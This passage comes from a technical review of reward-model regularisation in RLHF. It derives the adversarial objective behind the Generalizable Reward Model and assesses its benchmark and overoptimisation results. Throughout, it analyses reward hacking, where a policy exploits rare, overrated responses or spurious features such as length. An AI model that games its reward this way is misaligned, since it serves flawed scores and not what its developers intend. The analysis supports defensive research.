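An error of $\delta$ in the difference between the two scores multiplies the odds by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. A one-point error multiplies them by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

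Suppose that the true reward of $c$ in the example is 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 3. With correct scores and $\beta = 1$, the optimised policy would produce $c$ about 0.18 times as often as $a$. With the mistaken score, it produces $c$ 3.7 times as often as $a$, so the ratio is about 20 times too high. This policy's average true reward is 0.20, half the reference policy's 0.40.

He and colleagues attribute the harm to errors that reverse the order of two responses. If the reward model ranks two responses correctly but overstates the gap between them, the policy still shifts probability toward the better one, though it becomes less varied.

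The reference probabilities limit which reward errors matter. If one response is a thousand times rarer than another under the reference policy, its reward must be higher by $\beta\log 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$, for the optimised policy to produce both equally often. That is 6.9 points at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.69 at $\beta = 0.1$. He and colleagues point out that the same factor also suppresses good responses, because if two images have equal scores and the reference model rarely produces one of them, the optimised model will rarely produce it either.

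GARDO concludes that only samples with spurious rewards need a KL penalty. The ratio does not identify those samples, so GARDO penalises the roughly 10% whose scores look suspiciously high compared with those from two other reward models. It also periodically replaces the reference model with the current model.

He and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, which they trained for 600 steps to render legible text. With no penalty, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but a separate learned measure of human preference fell from 9.70 to 8.11. A uniform penalty kept the preference score at 9.89, but accuracy reached only 0.86. GARDO reached an accuracy of 0.92 and a preference score of 9.75. Part of this result came from an additional bonus for varied images, without which the preference score was 9.22, below its starting value. The experiment supports selective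 penalties but doesn't isolate their effect, and it didn't test text generation by language models.

### Estimating the partition function

The adversarial term contains $\beta \log Z$ itself, so the cancellation does not help here. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, far too many to sum over. Yang and colleagues considered the single minimisation with preferred responses as the baseline, but did not use it because computing $Z$ was too inefficient.

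However, $Z$ is also the average of $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ over the reference policy's responses, so one can estimate it from samples. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, draw $N$ responses to each prompt and compute

$$\hat V = \beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\big(r(y_i)/\beta\big)\Big)$$

Brantley and colleagues used eight samples and $\beta = 0.5$ on mathematics problems, where a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. The estimated value is too low on average because the logarithm is concave, but they show that this bias shrinks quickly as $N$ grows if the reference policy solves the problem often enough. Policies trained with these estimates were about as accurate as those from standard methods and took as little as half the training time. Unlike in the theory, they trained the policy with a much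 smaller $\beta$ of 0.001, so the estimated values and the policy correspond to different penalty strengths.

Eight samples worked when $\exp(r/\beta)$ was always either 1 or 7.4, because no single response could dominate the average. Sampling can work much less well with learned reward models. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a flaw that the reward model scores at 10, and all the others score 0. At $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is about 23, the value is 3.1, and the optimised policy would produce flawed responses 96% of the time. Eight samples would miss the flaw 99.2% of the time, giving an estimated value of 0. A 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed response would require about 3,000 samples. Plain sampling therefore tends to fail on the rare, highly scored text that adversarial training is meant to find.

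Other estimators, designed for training policies, do not solve this problem. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) computes $Z$ from dataset responses that share a prompt, whereas an earlier method trained a second network to predict $\beta \log Z$. If the dataset contains no flawed responses, the estimate does not account for them.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gets an exact partition function by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. If there are no ties, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $Z$ is always $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. This is convenient for training a policy, but $\beta \log Z$ is then the same for every reward model, so minimising it cannot correct any scores.

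Alternatively, we can train a policy against the reward model and use its responses as approximate samples from $\pi^*$. The trained policy's value is a lower bound on $\beta \log Z$, because $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Reinforcement learning can get much closer to $\beta \log Z$ than an estimate from a few reference samples, since once it finds responses that exploit a rare flaw in the reward model, it makes them more common. Best-of-n sampling is a substitute that takes less compute.

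### Other penalties

The exponential comes from the choice of KL as the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the closed form with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0$$

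and solving for $\pi(y)$ turns the logarithm into an exponential. A different penalty has a different derivative, and so produces a different policy.

A chi-squared penalty charges for the squared relative change in each probability. If we scale it as $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big(\tfrac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\big)^2$, so that it agrees with the KL penalty for small changes, the same steps give

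$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\; 1 + \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is again whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows linearly with reward, and low-scoring responses can drop out entirely. In the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, the optimum is 0.4 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 0.6 for $c$.

The penalty can also use forward KL, which swaps the two distributions in the divergence. According to *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), the optimal policy is then $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, with $\lambda$ above the highest reward. The paper also shows that forward KL does not prevent collapse, because a large enough lead in reward still gives one response nearly all the probability.

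The lead in reward that a response needs to dominate the policy depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a thousand and its reward exceeds that of every other response by the same margin. To take 99% of the probability, it needs a lead of $11.5\beta$ under the usual KL penalty, about $100\beta$ under forward KL and about $990\beta$ under chi-squared. For the same $\beta$, a chi-squared penalty therefore makes it much harder for rare text to gain probability, whether that text is overrated or excellent.

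Under all these changes, the derivative of the value with respect to $r(y)$ is still the best policy's probability of producing $y$, as long as the penalty does not depend on the rewards. The inversion behind DPO also largely still works, because $\lambda$ cancels between two responses to the same prompt, though under chi-squared it does not give exact reward differences for responses with zero probability. These penalties lack an explicit formula for the value as simple as $\beta \log Z$, because $\lambda$ generally has to be found numerically for each prompt.

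## How the adversarial term becomes a training loss on preferred responses

Calculating the partition function for text takes too much compute, so Yang and colleagues use algebra to rewrite the adversarial term without it. The result is a training loss that falls as a language model gives more probability to the responses annotators preferred. This loss takes little compute because a language model can calculate the probability of a given text in a single pass. Developers already use it for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

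The derivation has four premises:

1. A baseline policy has an average reward of zero.
2. The preferred responses serve as that baseline.
3. Part of the preference loss can be rewritten as a DPO loss.
4. A separate output layer, trained as a language model, can stand in for the optimised policy.

Premises 1 to 3 lead to an exact restatement of the game with a baseline. Premise 4 changes the objective, and the resulting loss no longer measures what an adversary could gain.

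### A baseline with an average reward of zero

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, introduced the zero-average premise. Their method, VPO, penalises a reward function by the highest value that any policy could reach under it. To keep a constant added to every score from changing that value, they admit only reward functions that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] = 0$$

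Mei and colleagues call $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ the calibration policy. The condition must hold for every reward function that training might consider, not just the true one. Yang and colleagues state it as a property of one fixed policy and the reward model being trained. Taken literally, the condition is hard to meet, because the network's scores change at every update and their average will drift from zero unless something re-centres them.

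However, the condition excludes very little in substance. Subtracting a reward function's baseline average from all its scores produces a function that satisfies the condition and has the same preference loss and optimised policy. The condition fixes only one average over all prompts, so the scores for one prompt can rise by 5 while those for an equally common prompt fall by 5. These shifts don't matter here, because they also cancel in the average of $\beta \log Z$.

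The derivation then uses the formula that expresses a reward through its optimised policy. Rearranged, it says that for every response $y$

$$\beta\log Z(x) - r(x,y) = -\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $y$, we can average both sides over the baseline's responses. The average reward is zero by assumption, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\beta\log Z(x)\big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

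One displayed line in Yang and colleagues' version has $\log Z$ where it should have $\beta \log Z$. The two are equal when $\beta = 1$, but in the earlier three-response example, where $\beta = 0.5$, the line would give 4.43 instead of 2.22. The next line includes the missing factor, so the conclusion is correct. Mei and colleagues' derivation has the same error, while Liu and colleagues include the factor.

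If the baseline's average reward is not zero, the right-hand side equals $\beta \log Z$ minus that average. This is the adversarial term in Liu and colleagues' game, which subtracts the baseline's reward explicitly and so needs no assumption about its average. The zero-average premise is therefore a convention that saves writing the subtraction, but it makes the result look like the best policy's total value when it is that policy's advantage over the baseline.

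### The preferred responses as the baseline

With the preferred responses as baseline, the adversarial term becomes

$$-\gamma\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim D}\big[\log\pi^*(y_w\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The constant contains only the reference policy's probabilities, which do not change during training. The rest is $\gamma\beta$ times the negative log-likelihood of the preferred responses, so minimising it favours rewards whose optimised policy assigns those responses high probability.

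The three-response example confirms this. With scores of 1, 0 and 3 and $\beta = 1$, the best policy's value is 1.71. If $a$ is the preferred response, the baseline's reward is 1 and the best policy's advantage is $1.71 - 1 = 0.71$. The optimised policy produces $a$ with probability 0.1975, compared with the reference policy's 0.4, and $-\log(0.1975/0.4)$ is also 0.71. At $\beta = 0.5$, both calculations give 1.22.

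The log-likelihood depends on the mistaken score of $c$ even though $c$ appears in no comparison, because a policy that mostly produces $c$ assigns little probability to $a$. If the score of $c$ falls from 3 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, the probability of $a$ rises from 0.20 to 0.54 and the advantage drops from 0.71 to −0.29.

The advantage would be lowest if the optimised policy reproduced the preferred responses exactly. In the example, the policy would then always produce $a$, and the advantage would be $\log 0.4$, or −0.92. The advantage approaches this limit as the score of $a$ rises further above the scores of both alternatives, but never reaches it.

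This target is strange for real datasets because most prompts have only one or a few preferred responses, so the baseline for each prompt concentrates on a few exact texts. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer a probability of $e^{-100}$, which is plausible for a text of about a hundred tokens. For the optimised policy to produce that answer half the time, the answer's score would have to exceed everything else by about $100\beta$, or 10 points at $\beta = 0.1$. Equally good paraphrases would be among the responses it has to outscore. A small $\gamma$ and the network's inability to memorise every answer both limit this effect, but the formula itself does not account for two texts being equally good.

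Mei and colleagues call the preferred responses a "heuristic choice" of baseline. Their synthetic experiments use the reference policy instead, which makes the adversarial term a KL divergence between the reference policy and the optimised one. The algebra works for any fixed baseline whose responses the reference policy can produce, but only the preferred responses give an SFT loss on data that every preference dataset already contains.

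### Rewriting part of the preference loss

Yang and colleagues next split the Bradley-Terry loss into two parts, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. They leave the larger part as it is. In the smaller part they replace each reward with its expression in terms of the optimised policy, which gives the DPO loss of that policy. The full objective is now

$$\min_{r}\Big\{(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(r) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi^*_r) - \gamma\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim D}\big[\log\pi^*_r(y_w\mid x)\big]\Big\}$$

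where $\pi^*_r$ is the optimised policy for $r$.

This rewriting is exact, so any value of $\alpha$ gives the same objective. In the example, the Bradley-Terry loss for preferring $a$ to $b$ is $-\log\sigma(1)$, or 0.31, and the DPO loss computed from the optimised policy's probabilities is also 0.31. Yang and colleagues then give the DPO loss its own weight, but as long as $\pi^*_r$ is the optimised policy for $r$, a larger weight only counts the same preferences more heavily.

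They observe that the DPO loss comes from the preference loss and the SFT loss from the adversarial term, and suggest that this may be why SFT helped more in their experiments. The algebra implies even more strongly that an exact DPO term would not help beyond reweighting the preferences. Their DPO variant still improved the reward model, so at least that improvement must have another cause.

### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

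Inverse reinforcement learning is the established problem of choosing rewards under which observed behaviour would be likely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the goal is to find good behaviour.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every action earns zero, for example, then all behaviour is optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity with a probabilistic model in which the chance of a route $\zeta$ grows exponentially with its reward:

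$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top f(\zeta)\big)}{Z(\theta)}$$

The vector $f(\zeta)$ counts features of the route, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and $\theta$ holds a weight for each. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that reproduce the demonstrators' average features, so it adds no preference beyond matching those averages. It is also the optimised policy at $\beta = 1$ when the reference policy assigns all routes equal probability. With a different reference policy, the criterion changes from highest entropy to smallest KL divergence from the reference.

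Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They weighted 22 features of roads and turns to make the recorded trips as probable as possible. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

The partition function was manageable on a road network because many routes pass through the same road segments. An algorithm can work backwards from the destination and reuse what it has computed for each segment. Text doesn't allow this reuse, because a language model's state is usually defined as the prompt and everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state.

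Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, combine this approach with preference data. They look for a reward that makes the recorded preferences likely and whose optimised policy makes a set of demonstrations likely. If the demonstrations are the preferred responses and their weight is $\gamma\beta$, this objective follows from Yang and colleagues' premises 1 and 2. Li and colleagues update the reward and policy in turn, which keeps the policy tied to the reward but requires extra computation. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) learns from demonstrations alone. This is appealing in practice because preference labels are noisy and expensive to collect, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out.

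The connection also clarifies what the adversarial term adds to the preference loss. For a pair of responses, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))\big)$$

and the preferred response's contribution to the adversarial term, before multiplying by $\gamma\beta$, is

$$\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y_w)}{\beta}\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss compares the preferred response only with the one an annotator rejected, while the adversarial term compares it with everything the reference policy might have written. These extra comparisons, which no annotator made, push down the reward for unfamiliar text.

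The analogy with taxi drivers is weaker for preferred responses. A driver who knows the city has effectively chosen among all the routes, so an unused route was probably worse, but an annotator chose between only two answers, and both may have been poor. Treating the winner as a demonstration assumes that it also beats answers the annotator never saw. Li and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using separate demonstrations, though they caution that demonstrations alone do not mark precise boundaries, such as the one between permitted and forbidden answers in safety-related tasks.

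### What the exact term does to a spurious feature

Ziebart and colleagues' choice of a linear reward makes it possible to see what happens to a single feature. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x,y)$. The derivative of the adversarial term with respect to one weight is

$$\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[f_k\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{preferred}}\big[f_k\big]\Big)$$

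As with the scores of single responses, minimising the term lowers the weights of features that appear more often under the optimised policy than under the baseline, and raises the weights of those that appear less often. Apart from scaling and sign, this is the gradient in Ziebart and colleagues' paper. The term stops changing a feature's weight when the feature's average is the same under both, whether or not the feature is related to quality.

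The following calculation applies the formula to length. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Suppose that half of the reference policy's responses are long and half are short, every preference pair contains one of each, and the long one wins 70% of the time. The only feature is length, which equals 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. On the preference loss alone, the best weight is again 0.85. With the adversarial term, the best weight $w$ solves

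$$\big(\sigma(w) - 0.7\big) + \gamma\big(\sigma(w/\beta) - 0.7\big) = 0$$

where $\sigma(w/\beta)$ is the share of long responses under the optimised policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ the solutions are:

| $\gamma$ | Weight on length | Long responses under the optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 86% |
| very large | 0.085 | 70% |

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the weight falls by a sixth, but the policy still writes long answers 99.9% of the time because dividing by $\beta$ multiplies the reduced weight by ten. Liu and colleagues set the coefficient corresponding to $\gamma$ to 0.005 in their language-model experiments, which would lower the weight in this example only from 0.847 to 0.840.

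No value of $\gamma$ removes the length bias. Even a very large $\gamma$ leaves a positive weight on length, and the policy then produces long answers 70% of the time, which matches their share of the preferred responses. If length has no value in itself, the weight should be zero and the policy should produce long answers 50% of the time.

The reduction depends on $\beta$ being small. At $\beta = 1$, the best weight is 0.85 for every $\gamma$, because the optimised policy already writes long answers 70% of the time and the averages match. At $\beta = 2$, the adversarial term would increase the weight. The term counteracts the policy's exaggeration of the annotators' preference, not the preference itself.

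The adversarial term would shrink the weight on accuracy by exactly as much as the weight on length if half of the reference policy's responses were accurate, every pair contained one accurate and one inaccurate response, and the accurate one won 70% of the time, because nothing in the equation refers to length. The reduction depends on how consistently a feature wins. If accurate responses won 95% of the time, the preference loss alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.94, and $\gamma = 1$ would reduce it to 2.20. This is a reduction of a quarter, compared with nearly four fifths for length. The adversarial term can therefore improve the balance between a strong genuine preference and a weak bias, but it would also preserve a strong bias better than a weak genuine preference.

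A feature that appears in no preference pair behaves differently. Bukharin and colleagues' unpunctuated responses are an example. Suppose that one reference response in a thousand lacks punctuation and that the reward model gives this feature a weight of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimised policy would omit punctuation 96% of the time. The feature's average among preferred responses is zero, so the adversarial term always pushes the weight down, and the preference loss does not counteract this because it does not depend on the weight. Once the weight has fallen to 0.5, the policy omits punctuation 13% of the time, and at zero the share is back to one in a thousand. The adversarial term still pushes the weight down below zero, but the effect soon becomes negligible.

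The adversarial term can even create a shortcut. For example, both responses might open with "Certainly" in 60% of the pairs, and neither in the rest. The weight on this opening then has no effect on the preference loss, because it never distinguishes the two responses in a pair. If the reference policy uses the opening only 10% of the time, the adversarial term raises its weight until the optimised policy uses it 60% of the time, which requires a weight of 0.26 at $\beta = 0.1$. This could happen when one model wrote the responses in the dataset and another serves as the reference policy. Fine-tuning the reference policy on similar responses first would bring its rate closer to the dataset's.

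### A separate head in place of the optimised policy

All of these calculations assume that the log-likelihood belongs to $\pi^*_r$, the policy that the rewards determine. Computing that log-likelihood exactly would again require the partition function, so Yang and colleagues instead give the reward model two output layers, or heads, on the same internal representation. The reward head produces the score, and the language-model head produces next-token probabilities, which stand in for $\pi^*_r$ in the loss. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation relaxes the relationship between the reward and its optimised policy.

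The replacement breaks the identity that the derivation depends on. In the earlier example, with $\beta = 1$ and scores of 1, 0 and 3, if the language-model head learns to give $a$ a probability of 0.9, the formula for the best policy's advantage gives $-\log(0.9/0.4)$, or −0.81. This would mean that no policy could do as well as the preferred response. But the reward head still gives $c$ a score of 3, so a policy trained on its scores would still produce $c$ 73% of the time and have an advantage of 0.71.

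The language-model head's loss is therefore not an upper bound on what an adversary can extract, and it can approach its minimum while the reward model remains as exploitable as before. The gradients also differ, because the exact term lowers the reward of whatever the optimised policy would produce, while the language-model head's loss lowers that head's probability for other text and never directly changes the reward head's weights.

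The loss on preferred responses can still influence the scores through the layers that the two heads share. Yang and colleagues argue that these shared parameters capture some of the lost correlation. They also give a reason for the design that does not involve an adversary. A new reward head starts with random weights, and training it can distort useful features that the underlying model learned in pretraining, while a text-generation loss helps preserve them. This second argument still holds after the substitution, but it is a reason to expect better generalisation overall, not particular protection against a policy that searches for high scores.

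Yang and colleagues' SFT loss also differs in form from the derived one. They use $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x))$ instead of the plain negative log-likelihood so that one regularisation weight suits both the SFT and DPO variants. For a long response, this mostly rescales the loss. If the log-probability is −100 and $\beta$ is 0.1, their loss is almost exactly 10, which is $\beta$ times the negative log-likelihood. Their default regularisation weight of 0.01 would then correspond to a $\gamma$ of about 0.01 in the exact game, if the language-model head were the optimised policy.

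Liu et al. and Mei et al. do not need the substitution because they train the policy and let it define the reward, so the two always correspond. Yang et al. wanted a standalone reward model that can score any policy's answers. The derivation explains where that model's loss came from, but only experiments can show whether the loss makes its scores harder to exploit.

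## Text-generation losses as a regulariser: the method and its results

Yang and colleagues introduced their two-headed reward model, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), in 2024. Both heads take the same hidden states as input, which are the vectors the network computes for a text just before its output. The language-model head is the base model's original output layer. The reward head is new and has one intermediate layer of 1,024 units, or is a single linear layer in a simpler variant. Scoring a response uses only the reward head, so the language-model head adds computation only during training.

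The training loss is a weighted sum,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(r) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\alpha$ is 0.01 by default, or 0.001 for the linear head. Yang and colleagues tried three versions of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$, all with $\beta = 0.1$. One is the DPO loss, with the base model as the reference. For a single preference pair, the other two are

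$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{noref}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language-model head, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{noref}}$ is the DPO loss without its reference model. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but the loss then compares raw probabilities, which are lower for longer texts. If the preferred response has a log-probability of −150 and the rejected one −100, the reference-free loss is 5.0. If the two values are swapped, the loss is 0.007. Pairs with a long preferred response therefore dominate this loss.

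The losses also regularise with different strengths at the same $\alpha$. For a preferred response with a log-probability of −100, the SFT loss raises that log-probability with a gradient of almost exactly $\beta$ throughout training. The DPO loss starts with half that gradient and weakens as the head learns to distinguish the two responses. It also lowers the rejected response's log-probability with a gradient of equal size, so it does much less to preserve the head's general ability to generate text.

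### Accuracy on preference data

The training data came from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and the base models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. Most runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly for Gemma-2B. Unified-Feedback is the in-distribution test, and the other two test sets come from different sources.

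| Reward model | Pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 400K | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 400K | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM, DPO | 400K | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| GRM, reference-free | 400K | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
| GRM, SFT | 400K | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | 40K | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 40K | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
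| GRM, DPO | 40K | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| GRM, reference-free | 40K | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| GRM, SFT | 40K | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 pairs, the SFT version gains 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment, which tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, but only 1.1 points in distribution. With 40,000 pairs, the gains are 8.4 and 2.7 points. Yang and colleagues describe all three versions as consistently better than the baselines, which is slightly too strong. One baseline, an ensemble that averages the scores of three separately trained reward models, has the best MT-Bench result at 400,000 pairs and beats the DPO version on HHH-Alignment at 40,000.

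The choice of loss hardly matters with 400,000 training pairs, but with 40,000 the SFT version performs best and the DPO version worst. The difference in regularisation strength is a simpler explanation for this than the SFT loss's adversarial origin, and Yang and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ separately for each loss.

On RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, GRM modestly improved the scores of 2-billion-parameter models trained on 400,000 pairs, from 68.2 to 70.8, or to 71.5 with the linear head. Label smoothing, a standard method that penalises overconfident predictions, reached 70.6. Mistral-7B improved much more. With 40,000 pairs, GRM with SFT scored 78.4, compared with 68.2 for the ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs and 76.3 for the one trained on ten times as many. An 8-billion-parameter GRM, with all its weights trained on a larger dataset,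 scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same base and data.

Accuracy can be sensitive to $\alpha$, the weight on the text loss. In a variant that used the plain negative log-likelihood, accuracy on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs was 80.7 at $\alpha = 0.001$ and 72.4 at $\alpha = 0.005$. For long responses, $\alpha = 0.001$ in this variant is almost the same setting as the default, because $\beta$ scales the default loss down by a factor of ten. Yet the default scored 78.7, two points lower, so small differences on this test set are weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

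### Gold-reward curves

In the gold-reward experiments, Yang and colleagues tested whether better accuracy carries over to optimisation. They labelled 20,000 pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on them, and used the proxies to select the best of up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. With Mistral-7B proxies, GRM's selections reached an average gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model, whose gold score levelled off or fell at high KL. The gold model is also a Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback, so a proxy that keeps more of the original Mistral features may agree with the gold model more often than it would with people.

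The PPO runs used no KL penalty, which is the hardest objective for a reward model, although a single pass over 20,000 samples would leave the policy well short of the optimum. The baselines' gold scores still began to fall early, while GRM's rose with its proxy score. The policy trained against the minimum of three ensemble scores ended up repeating the same few words. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with a Gemma-2B GRM 68 times and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 27 times, with 5 ties.

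Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment after flipping 25% of the preference labels at random. Most baselines overoptimised more severely, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. This is probably the most useful result for practice, since Yang and colleagues say that around 20 to 30% of the labels in human preference data are inconsistent.

### How the results have held up

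Researchers proposing competing methods have since used GRM as a baseline, with mixed results. Unlike GRM's inventors, they have an incentive to show it performing poorly.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared the SFT version of GRM with ordinary Bradley-Terry training on a smaller and a larger sample of Unified-Feedback. Each cell below gives the ordinary reward model's accuracy, then GRM's.

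| Base model and sample | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 66.0 → 71.1 | 61.5 → 76.0 | 65.8 → 74.9 | 61.1 → 65.0 |
| Gemma 2B, larger | 69.5 → 75.3 | 73.3 → 83.3 | 70.5 → 76.2 | 67.3 → 69.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, smaller | 71.2 → 75.1 | 82.4 → 85.1 | 72.2 → 74.7 | 67.5 → 78.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger | 74.5 → 75.2 | 81.9 → 84.4 | 73.6 → 73.7 | 76.4 → 75.8 |

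On the original base model, GRM's gains on Unified-Feedback, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are larger than Yang and colleagues reported, and those on RewardBench are similar. On the newer Gemma 2 with more data, the gains nearly disappear, and GRM is slightly worse on RewardBench. In that setting, a margin loss, which trains the model to leave a wider score gap when one response is much better, did better than GRM on every test except RewardBench. The averages also obscure drops in individual categories. For Gemma 2B on the larger sample, GRM raised the RewardBench safety score from 65.5 to 80.3 but lowered the reasoning score from 71.9 to 61.8.

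The optimisation results seem less reliable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, closely followed the original set-up, with the same gold model and Gemma-2B policy. Under PPO, the gold scores for both GRM and the ordinary reward model rose quickly and then fell. Under best-of-n, GRM's gold score rose slowly and levelled off. They then trained the reward models on a different preference collection and optimised on Unified-Feedback prompts. With Gemma-2B, GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n. With Mistral-7B, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed clear overoptimisation. They also report that training was unstable and sensitive to the weight on the text loss, which fits the drop from 80.7 to 72.4 above. Overall, GRM often seems to delay overoptimisation in small models, but it does not seem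 to prevent it reliably.

### Why does it work?

The adversarial derivation may explain the gains, although it applies less directly when the language-model head is separate. Alternatively, the text loss may keep the randomly initialised reward head from distorting the features the base model has learned. Yang and colleagues take the idea of feature distortion from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), who studied it in theory and in computer vision.

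The mechanism is easiest to see with a linear head, where the reward is $r = w^\top h$ for a hidden state $h$. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the preferred response's hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_w} = -\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)\big)\,w$$

When training starts, the scores are nearly equal, so the first factor is about one half, and $w$ is random. The first updates therefore move the hidden states of preferred responses along a random direction and those of rejected responses the opposite way. The reward head soon learns to score the training pairs from the altered features, but nothing ensures that these features remain useful for other kinds of text. The language-model head counteracts this because its weights are already trained. If an update damages the features it relies on, the text loss rises and its gradient opposes the change.

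To check this, Yang and colleagues compared GRM with a reward model whose base network was frozen, so only the reward head was trained. They used just 8,000 pairs, since distortion should do the most harm when data is scarce.

| Reward model, 8K pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base network | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
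| GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

Fine-tuning improved in-distribution accuracy by 3.9 points and reduced accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 3.7, as distortion predicts. Yang and colleagues describe accuracy on both unfamiliar test sets as worse after fine-tuning, but on MT-Bench it was unchanged. With 40,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning beat the frozen model on every test set. Distortion could still have been reducing its accuracy, with the benefit of more data hiding the loss. GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment was 6.8 points at 8,000 pairs, 8.4 at 40,000 and 6.4 at 400,000, so it did not shrink steadily with more data.

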